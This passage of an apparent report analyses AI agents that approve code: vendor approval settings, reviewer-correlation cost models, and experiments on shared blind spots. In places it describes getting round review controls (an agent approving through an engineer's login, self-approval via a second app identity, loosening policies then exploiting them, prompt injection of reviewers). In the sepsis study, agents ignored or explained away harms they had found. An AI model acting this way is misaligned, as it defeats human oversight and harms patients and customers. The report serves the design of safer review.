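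Some of these limits depend on a language model following its instructions. Cursor's template prompt *Assign PR reviewers* tells the agent never to approve high-risk changes, to withdraw its approval if an update raises the risk, and not to approve anything that needs a code owner's review. If the model mistakes a dangerous change for a low-risk one, the first instruction won't stop the agent from approving it. GitHub's code-owner setting would still block the merge, because it depends only on which files changed. A post in *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a Cursor forum thread started by Reid_Greer, makes the same case for checking file paths, which is crude but can't skip a database change "because it decided the change was minor".

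Cursor intends its approval agent to accept work by its own coding agent. Reid_Greer reported that the approval agent had rated one such pull request low-risk and found that the checks passed, but withheld approval because an expected comment was missing. Cursor's staff changed this behaviour and asked Reid_Greer to confirm that the approval agent now automatically approved clean pull requests from the coding agent.

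In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, another user complained that Cursor's automation couldn't approve pull requests opened by other Cursor automations, and asked for separate identities for creating and reviewing changes. As a workaround, the user thought of registering a separate GitHub application and letting the automation approve through that. This would satisfy a rule against approving one's own work, but the same person would control both accounts.

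### Claude Ship

Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a suite of agents for reviews, fixes and approvals. *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the three agents. Code Review, the commenting tool that Anthropic launched in March, ranks problems by severity. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and pushes commits in response to reviewers' comments. Claude Approvals identifies who still has to approve a pull request, and can approve it itself.

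Claude Approvals follows a policy file in the repository. Each rule covers certain paths and sets how many people must approve a change and whether Claude may approve it. A rule can also depend on the number of lines changed, for example, or on a model's assessment of how risky the change is. When a change falls under several rules, the strictest one applies. Companies can first run a policy in "observe mode", which shows the results without enforcing them.

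Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes how a change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it. The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the company has made it a required check on GitHub. The author can count toward the number of people a rule requires, so a rule requiring one person may involve nobody else. A rule requiring no people can let a bot's change merge without human review. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can meet that requirement.

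Allowing Claude to approve changes doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. In that case, its approval means only that the change fits the policy. A company that wants the code reviewed first has to make a passing Code Review a condition of approval.

For customers who don't want Claude to approve or merge pull requests, Anthropic points to branch protection. Requiring one approval isn't enough if Claude can give it. The customer also needs to require approval from a code owner or from a team made up only of people.

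Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. Cursor's agent takes a similar precaution and requires human review if it can't find the earlier version of a policy. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, although administrators separately control whether it can approve pull requests.

Once a company meets the prerequisites for Claude Approvals, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn it on. Someone could also loosen a policy in one pull request and take advantage of the change in the next. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) objects that Anthropic's permissive starter policy leaves the files that steer agents unguarded. Mawer recommends letting a model's risk judgement add reviewers but never remove them, so that a mistaken "low risk" label would leave the normal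 requirement in place. This gives up some of the time that automatic approval could save, though a company could still use file paths to let Claude approve changes to documentation.

| Tool | Can it approve? | What limits its approval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Yes, if administrators allow it | File paths chosen by repository administrators |
| Cursor PR Routing & Approval | Yes, for low-risk changes | A risk threshold, policy files and the agent's instructions |
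| Claude Code Review | No, it comments | Not applicable |
| Claude PR Steward | Its job is to push fixes | Not applicable |
| Claude Approvals | Yes, where the policy allows it | Rules based on paths, facts about the change and risk judgements |

GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it meets all the conditions, so the AI tools that approve code don't need to merge it themselves, and their approval may be the last step before the merge.

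### A repository where AI may approve documentation

Suppose an online shop wants Copilot to approve changes to its documentation, its payments team to approve any change to payment code, and an engineer to approve everything else. The shop sets up two GitHub teams, "engineers" and "payments", and adds only people to them.

To protect the main branch, the administrator requires one approval, code-owner review and test results from a named application. The rules also dismiss stale approvals and apply to administrators. The administrator lets Copilot approve changes only to the text pages in the documentation folder, because that folder may also contain scripts that run when the shop builds its website. A separate rule, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025), makes Copilot review each pull request automatically and again after every push.

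The CODEOWNERS file then contains:

```
*                @shop/engineers
/docs/**/*.md
CLAUDE.md        @shop/engineers
GEMINI.md        @shop/engineers
REVIEW.md        @shop/engineers
/payments/       @shop/payments
```

GitHub applies the last line that matches each file. The first line assigns every file to the engineers, and the second removes the owner from documentation pages. The next three restore an owner for files that Copilot reads as review instructions, in case someone puts one in the documentation folder. The last line assigns payment code to the payments team.

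When an engineer opens a pull request that only corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, Copilot can give the one required approval, and the change merges once the tests pass. If the pull request also edits a file in the payments folder, a member of the payments team must approve it, even if Copilot has already approved it.

If a payments engineer asks Copilot to change how refunds are rounded, that engineer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another member of the team should have to approve the change. But GitHub's wording may allow the requester's approval to satisfy the code-owner rule while an engineer from another team supplies the approval that counts. The organization should test this case before relying on the settings.

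File paths also don't always show how risky a change is. A help page that tells business customers which bank account to pay into is documentation, so Copilot could approve a change to the account number. The shop should use CODEOWNERS to make the payments team the owner of that page and of any shared code that calculates prices.

The settings offer no protection if a payments engineer runs an agent that can use the engineer's login. The agent could approve a colleague's change to the refund code without the engineer seeing it. GitHub would treat the code-owner requirement as met and record an approval by a member of the payments team.

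## Models of when an AI approval can stand in for a human one

A second reviewer helps by catching defects the first one missed, so a tired colleague may add more than an AI reviewer that has an excellent record but overlooks the same defects as the first reviewer. Two small calculations with hypothetical numbers show how much this matters.

### When reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose agents at a company submit 2,500 pull requests, and 50 of them contain a defect. An AI reviewer misses 30% of defects, so it approves 15 of the 50. The company adds a second AI reviewer that also misses 30%. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second misses 30% of those 15, so 4.5 defects get through on average.

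Unrelated misses are unlikely, though. The 15 defects that got past the first reviewer are probably harder than average, and a reviewer running on a similar model may overlook them for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this overlap with a correlation, r. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same defects. If each reviewer misses a share m of defects, the share that both miss is:

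m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and r = 0.5, that is 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, so 9.75 of the 50 defects get through, more than twice as many as before. The second reviewer misses 30% of all defects but 65% of those the first one missed.

People can easily assume that r is 0 without noticing. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, states that two tools that each find 55% of defects find 79.8% between them, which is the result when r is 0. If r were 0.5, they would find about 67%.

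Adding more reviewers of the same type doesn't solve the problem. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, n reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so at r = 0.5 no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander also borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some faults get past every reviewer of a given type, while the reviewers miss the remaining faults independently. With the numbers above, about 8.8 of the 50 defects would get past every reviewer. A third reviewer would reduce the number of missed defects from 9.75 to about 9, but adding more could not reduce it below 8.8. This is the pessimistic case, because the same correlation could also arise if some defects were merely hard to spot.

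For approvals, a "miss" has to include every defective change the reviewer approves, even if its review names the defect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews its comments named the defect. A person reading the comments might have stopped those 16 changes, but an automatic approval would have let them merge.

### What a human reviewer is worth

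Now suppose the second reviewer is a person who also misses 30% of defects, and that r = 0.5. Let p be the chance that a change has a defect, d the share of defects that the AI misses and the human catches, and L the loss from a defect that gets through. Human review is worthwhile when p·d·L is greater than its cost.

Here p is 50 in 2,500, or 0.02. The AI misses 30% of defects and 19.5% get past both reviewers, so d is the difference, 0.105. Human review is worth 0.02 × 0.105 × $5,000 = $10.50 per change if a defect would cost $5,000, and $1,050 if it would cost $500,000.

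| Correlation, r | Defects that get through, of 50 | d | Value per change at L = $5,000 | Value per change at L = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.21 | $21 | $2,100 |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | 0.105 | $10.50 | $1,050 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time and costs $50, then at r = 0.5 the company loses about $40 on each review of a change that could cause a $5,000 loss, and gains about $1,000 when the potential loss is $500,000. The break-even loss is about $24,000. This supports risk tiers, in which the AI approves changes with potential losses below that amount and a person reviews those above it. If waiting for a reviewer costs the company another $100 per change, the break-even loss rises to about $71,000.

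*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking data that software has extracted from financial documents. It concludes that a single confidence threshold generally won't suit items with different losses, review costs and reviewers. The same reasoning is an argument against approving every pull request that an AI reviewer scores above, say, 95%.

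Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of d, which is hard to measure, in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found either before or after the merge. The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Human reviewers had caught 50% before merging, and the two together caught 82.1%, so the humans added about 10 percentage points.

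That is very close to the 0.105 above, partly by coincidence. The figure is 50% because Yang and colleagues built the test with roughly equal numbers of bugs from before and after merging. If reviewers had caught only a fifth of the bugs, they would have added about 4 points. The test also leaves out any bug that nobody found.

Neither calculation accounts for the harm of rejecting good code. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule that does. The rule rejects a change when its chance of failure is at least the harm of a wrong rejection divided by the combined harm of a wrong rejection and a wrong approval. This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and about 9% if a wrong approval is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

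Four AI reviewers received this rule along with code changes, half of which failed their tests. When a wrong approval cost ten times as much, the reviewers' decisions were worse than rejecting everything. Stating the costs also changed their estimates of the risk, which should depend only on the code. Losses fell for all four when ordinary software applied the rule to estimates the reviewers had given under equal costs. A company that sets tiers this way should therefore ask the AI how likely a change is to fail and work out the consequences separately.

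Even in the best arrangement that Kudum and colleagues tested, the AI approved nothing at the 9% threshold. Half of the changes were faulty, so the AI needed very strong evidence to put the risk of any one below 9%. The result is less discouraging for a repository where 2% of changes are defective, because most changes there would start out below the threshold.

### Where the calculation fails

Using the formula requires a value for p, and a company may have no way to estimate it for the defects that matter most. Suppose a catastrophic defect would cost $50 million, and the company has merged 10,000 changes without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000 but also with one in a million, and the company can't tell from it which is right. With d at 0.105, human review is worth about $1,575 per change at the higher rate and about $5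 at the lower one.

Rare defects can also lower d. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful. The value of d that a company measures in a month with many bugs may not hold after a year with few.

The average loss is of little use to a company that one bad change could bankrupt. And if a change causes $50 million in damage, a company worth $10 million can lose only $10 million, so customers and others bear the rest. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore do too little review.

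Even ordinary mistakes in assigning tiers can make human review more valuable. If one change in a hundred in the $5,000 tier could cost $500,000, the average loss in that tier is $9,950, and human review is worth about $21 instead of $10.50. That is still less than the $50 a review costs, but a company with cheaper reviews might decide differently.

The calculation is least reliable when someone causes the defect on purpose. Once the dishonest payroll engineer has found an edit that gets past the AI reviewer, the AI's chance of missing it rises from 30% to nearly 100%. p also rises if no colleague will look at the edit, because the engineer is then more likely to try.

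Ghanem and Al-Bander model audits of an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. When an outside firm audits the agent with an AI from the same model family, the audit finds and reports 29% of the faults the agent missed, averaged over four types of fault. If an attacker chooses the type, the chance that the audit finds and reports the fault is 9%. These figures come from assumed parameters, not measurements, but they show why sabotage should be treated separately from error, since the average can greatly overstate the chance of catching an attacker.

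### Monperrus's case against human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents have made most human code review redundant. Monperrus is a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, and this is a position paper with no new data. The argument runs as follows:

1. Code review exists to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. Agents can do all of this at least as well as people, for less money.
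2. Having people review agents' code gives no real assurance, because they approve whatever looks plausible, and people can't keep up with the volume.
3. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, while human review costs as much as ever. For routine changes, the cost now exceeds the benefit.
4. So agents should approve routine changes. People should keep the decisions on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

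The first premise is the weakest. Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that have already been reported, but a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. Yang and colleagues' test is closer to the real task, and the best agent in it missed more than a quarter of known bugs. AI reviewers did even worse on two large company codebases, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the project. Monperrus also lists team awareness as a goal but doesn't argue separately that agents serve it.

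The second premise has more support, since some of Vercel's human reviewers did rubber-stamp changes. But Monperrus adds that errors in AI-written code are invisible without running the tests or doing an exhaustive analysis that only an agent can do. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents mostly read the code, as people do, and spent only about 8% of their steps running it.

The third premise amounts to the claim that p·d·L has fallen below the cost of review, but Monperrus doesn't estimate any of these quantities. The trend at least favors the premise, since the best AI reviewer's detection rate in Yang and colleagues' test rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, at about $3 per review. With the illustrative numbers, the premise holds for the $5,000 change but not for the $500,000 one.

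The paper's conclusion sets roughly the same limit, so the paper supports risk tiers more than it supports ending code review. Yang and colleagues set a similar limit, accepting fully automated merging only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

Monperrus concedes that no defence fully protects AI reviewers from prompt injection. This makes even a policy of keeping people for high-risk changes hard to justify, because it doesn't help much if an attacker can make a harmful change look routine.

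### Shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that an agent may overlook flaws that a similar agent introduced, and proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly on different models, to all agree before a change merges. How well this works depends on r.

One experiment suggests that using different models doesn't make agents fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents using various models and programming languages write the same program, then ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

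Having three versions vote on each answer still cut average failures from 387 to 131. These agents were writing programs rather than reviewing them, so the result applies only loosely to review, but it suggests that several agents are better than one, though by less than if their errors were independent.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) makes the stronger objection that an AI reviewer without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. In a small test, four AI tools reviewed functions with planted bugs that broke specialist conventions. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. Claude also missed swapped fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and stated that the wrong values were the official ones. Gemini caught that swap every time.

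Zietsman used only a few bugs, chosen to test this argument. But Yang and colleagues found a similar failure in a real project, where every model endorsed a faulty condition because, according to both a code comment and the pull request's description, it did what the author intended.

A human reviewer might not know the medical coding rule either. This objection supports having someone who knows the rule write a test for it, which would catch the error whether a person or an AI reviews the code. It is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every change.

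### Lost understanding of the code

People also learn the code by reviewing it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, modify and maintain it safely. One developer in the study described having an AI analyse and fix a bug, then running the tests. The software kept working, but nobody learned how the code worked, and the team became more dependent on the AI.

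Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations and update documentation whenever code merges. But an explanation only helps if someone reads it, and a busy team may read it no more carefully than it read the code. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that come out of code review, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

In the cost calculation, understanding the code is a separate benefit on top of p·d·L. Reviewing the $5,000 change would be worthwhile if what the reviewer learned was worth about $40, perhaps because it shortened a later outage. Nobody seems to have measured the value of this understanding. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed reviewers who worry about merging code that no person can explain, but it didn't track whether that code later caused more trouble. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal,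 Miller and colleagues, 2026) drew on blog posts and Reddit threads and concluded that AI's effect depends on a team's expertise and how it organizes review. This theory is based on practitioners' opinions, and later studies would need to test it.

This objection is a reason for engineers to read code, not merely approve it. A team could let AI approve routine changes and still have engineers study some of them each week, choosing the ones they are likely to maintain.

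### Nobody left to answer for it

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that having a colleague to ask when an approved change fails may mean very little, because responsibility requires both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it. If agents produce 100 changes a day and a reviewer can properly understand 20, the reviewer keeps the authority but not the capacity. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review".

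Their argument is theoretical. It supports Monperrus's claim that mandatory human approval can become a formality, but an AI approval doesn't supply the missing person either. An earlier draft of Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* had people approve the agents' decisions from a summary, which could easily have become the same formality. In the June version, Monperrus instead says that organizations can govern AI review like any other automated check, and keeps a named human for regulated code.

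Farrag and Saber observe in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) that an approval also doesn't record what the approver understood. Crosley, who runs a pipeline much like the one Monperrus proposes, accepts in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* that agents inspect code better than people do. But Crosley objects that a person still has to decide what the code is for and answer for the result on any change that matters, so this work can't be a rare exception.

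Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a batch of changes or for the whole system, instead of for each decision. A low-risk tier, for example, could have an engineer who decides which changes belong in it, examines a sample of the AI's approvals and can suspend automatic approval. One person can understand the approval rule and find out how often it goes wrong, even though nobody can understand 100 changes a day.

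## Experiments on AI models checking each other's work

How much a second reviewer adds depends on r, the overlap between its misses and the first reviewer's. The calculations above assumed a value for r. Researchers have measured similar overlaps in students' programs, in models' answers to exam questions and, more recently, in AI reviews of code. Few of these studies tested decisions to approve or reject code, so most of the results apply to approval only loosely.

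### Working separately doesn't make mistakes independent

The best-known experiment is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It tested a technique in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the answer most of the programs give. This is very reliable if the programs fail independently, because two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

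In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

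The students had instructions not to discuss the work, yet students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. That works in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. The four had the same gap in their knowledge, which was enough to produce the same mistake without copying.

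The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence suggests, not that it is useless.

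Ron and colleagues gave their agents the same missile specification, and these agents also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Their most common shared mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to a different coding tool, which usually also meant a different developer's model, reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools. Only 21 programs failed at all, so this gap is a rough estimate.

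The choice of model mattered more in a broader test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs from one model. The sets from one model still solved slightly more problems overall, 92% against 90%, which can happen because a set's reliability also depends on how good the individual programs are.

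### Shared errors and favouritism

All of these experiments concern writing code, but a reviewer can go wrong in the same way, by sharing the author's mistaken belief and so missing the error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjusting for accuracy, agreement was higher between models from the same company, by about two percentage points among the 71 models and seven among the 349. The paper also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company, because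 a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had made the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the grading more closely. They start from a standard measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, their similarity score is (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after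 controlling for the judged model's accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when acting as a judge. A judge can also favour a similar model's responses without recognizing their style, because both models make the same mistake. Hiding who wrote the code might remove favouritism, but it doesn't correct a shared mistake.

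Favouritism also seems to shrink when the judge has something definite to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether AI reviewers had found errors planted in scientific papers. Over about 4,000 cases, they didn't meaningfully favour reviewers from their own model family. But these judges were looking for a known error, and a code reviewer usually doesn't know whether the code contains one.

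The evidence is mixed on whether the overlap will get worse as models improve. Two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The measures differ, since choosing the same wrong option on an exam is not the same as failing the same software test. The few exam questions that strong models still get wrong may also be unusually likely to have a tempting wrong option or a mistaken answer key, which would inflate the models' agreement.

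### The same model in a fresh session

The easiest second reviewer to set up is the same model that wrote the code, run in a new session that doesn't include the original conversation. The case for this rests on experiments like *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which compares how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4% on this measure. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which argues for fresh sessions, cites an average of 64.5% across 14 open-source models. In a new session the code looks like someone else's work, so the blind spot should disappear.

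Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), weakens the argument. It used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude found 28% of the errors on average when it reviewed in the original session and 27% in a fresh one. The fresh sessions raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. When asked for a second review in the original session, Claude found fewer errors and raised more false alarms. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's raw output, and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

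A model can catch many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable to attack, and flagged 70 of them. They knew enough to recognize most of these flaws but hadn't used that knowledge while writing the code. This is a good reason to add a review step, although the models missed the other 19 programs and we can't tell from this result whether a different model would have caught more.

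### Another model from the same developer, or from a different one

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) makes the most direct comparison for approval, because its judges had to accept or reject whole programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote about 210 wrong programs over three runs. It accepted 44.5% of them when it judged its own work. Qwen3-8B, a larger and more capable model from the same family, accepted 25.7%. Google's Gemma-3-12B, the only judge from a different family, accepted the most, at 60%. Qwen3-8B also accepted about 95% of the correct programs, so its lower rate didn't come from rejecting everything.

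The three judges unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 0.445 × 0.257 × 0.600, or 6.9%. Requiring all three to approve a program therefore let through fewer wrong programs than any single judge did, but more than twice as many as if their errors had been independent. This requirement would also have rejected at least 13% of the correct programs, because Gemma alone rejected that many. These models are far smaller than the ones companies use for code review, so the ranking may not carry over.

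*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models closer to current practice. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in its Codex tool, each solved 116 programming problems and then reviewed their own and each other's solutions without running the code. GPT-5.5 got 33 problems wrong. Claude repaired 26 of them and GPT-5.5 repaired 21. Claude got ten wrong, and each model repaired three of them.

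The reviews also broke some working solutions. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106, which lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, while Claude broke three. This may be partly because reviewers had to return a complete program, so an unsure reviewer could rewrite code that worked. A reviewer that can only approve or reject code wouldn't break it, though it might wrongly reject it. Not every repair shows that the reviewer found a bug, since one consisted of removing formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

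Song's experiment gives the best evidence for adding another developer's model, though it needs careful interpretation. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one Claude review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64 and neither found the other 65. The correlation between their misses (r) was therefore about 0.31, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example but well above zero.

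This result has three limitations. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. Song's automatic scoring looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials, and on code alone a fresh Claude session scored slightly higher once false alarms counted against them.

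| Experiment | Measure | Same model | Same developer, another model | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | Wrong programs accepted | 44.5% | 25.7% | 60% |
| Xiang and colleagues, drafts by GPT-5.5 | Failing drafts repaired | 21 of 33 | Not tested | 26 of 33 |
| Xiang and colleagues, drafts by Claude | Failing drafts repaired | 3 of 10 | Not tested | 3 of 10 |
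| Song, two reviews | Planted errors found | 64 of 150 | Not tested | 85 of 150, with one review by each model |

A weak model from another developer is a poor choice of reviewer. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 20% of the errors Song planted when it had the original request, fewer than Claude found in its own work. Models from other developers also raised a distinctive kind of false alarm, reporting that a tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist.

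*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is more favourable to reviewers from other model families. It compares all three kinds of checking on a range of problem-solving tasks and finds that these reviewers often help more than the same model or another from its family. As models get stronger, they become worse at checking their own work and better at checking other families' work. Together with the code experiments, this suggests choosing a reviewer that is from another developer and at least as capable as the author. If a company can have only one of these, the code experiments suggest prioritising capability.

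### Several narrow reviewers on one model

A company can also run several reviewers on the same model, each with a narrow job such as checking security, data handling or test coverage, in the hope that they won't miss the same problems. Anthropic is among the companies that use several reviewers.

*Broken by Default* gives some support to this. If a model misses a flaw because nothing prompted it to look there, asking it about security can reveal the flaw. A general reviewer checking for many things might well miss what a specialist finds.

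But a narrower prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In Zietsman's test, Claude's output described the swapped fuel reserve times as the official ones. A reviewer told to focus on aviation rules would presumably make the same mistake unless it was also given the regulations.

Nogueira and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports the same conclusion. They varied both the model and its instructions, which asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or something unconventional. Changing the instructions hardly affected which tests the programs failed. Changing the model had about twelve times as much effect on ordinary inputs, and more still on unusual inputs such as the largest allowed value. The evidence is indirect because the instructions changed how a model wrote code, not what a reviewer looked for. None of the experiments in this section gave one model several narrow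 review tasks and counted the defects that every review missed.

The claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, because dividing the work among five reviewers may give each kind of defect one careful check rather than five. That one check is valuable. But if the security reviewer misses a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, the test-coverage reviewer's different blind spots don't help, because it wasn't looking for security flaws.

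A company could measure how much protection its reviewers provide by planting known defects in old changes and recording which reviewers catch each one. If a model from another developer finds many defects that all the narrow reviewers missed, the narrow reviewers share blind spots. To guard against this, Monperrus recommends a specialized model for security reviews. Reviewers built on the same model may also be vulnerable to the same manipulation, so their agreement is weak evidence that a change is safe.

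How the company combines the reviews also matters. Zietsman describes a study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen in which models voting on solutions settled on the same plausible but wrong answers, a problem the researchers called the "popularity trap". A majority vote among reviewers has a similar weakness, because four reviewers that see nothing wrong will outvote the one that found the bug. Letting any one reviewer block the change avoids this but causes more false alarms.

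### When no agent checks the whole system

In the experiments so far, the reviewer had instructions to look for mistakes, but agents working as a team may not look for them at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same job, using five Claude models. In each team, a manager agent divided the work and the other eight agents each wrote one part.

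One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose, and teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models.

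The transcripts show that teams were less safe because they ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, and so less often discovered that it was missing sick patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. Some agents ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across the models, the single agent's safety advantage over the team averaged 24 points. It fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

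Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even though a reviewer had to approve an agent's work before it counted as finished. It made little difference whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, the other programmers or the manager. Telling them to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either, nor did making every agent personally responsible for safety. This is a bad sign for a pipeline that relies on one agent to approve another's part of the work.

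The best results came from naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The safety lead got the team to test the whole program and fix the problems it found. The written requirements had almost no effect on testing, but they appear to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

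The size of the problem is hard to predict. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the agents' failure to check explained less of the difference. The experiment used only Claude models and deliberately set conflicting goals. One of the five models, Sonnet 4.6, also labelled the transcripts. It received each run's outcome before reading the transcript, but had to quote evidence for every label.

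A safety lead that can rewrite any file helps make the change, so under separation of duties it shouldn't also approve it. A company using this arrangement would still need an approver outside the team, and that approver should test the assembled change instead of reading each agent's part separately.

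## What automatic merging of dependency updates has shown

Software projects were letting machines write and merge dependency updates years before coding agents existed. Dependencies are libraries of code that other people write and publish, and most programs rely on them. An online shop might use one library to format dates and another to exchange messages with its bank, and each relies on further libraries. Whenever a new version of a library comes out, the shop has to decide whether and when to adopt it.

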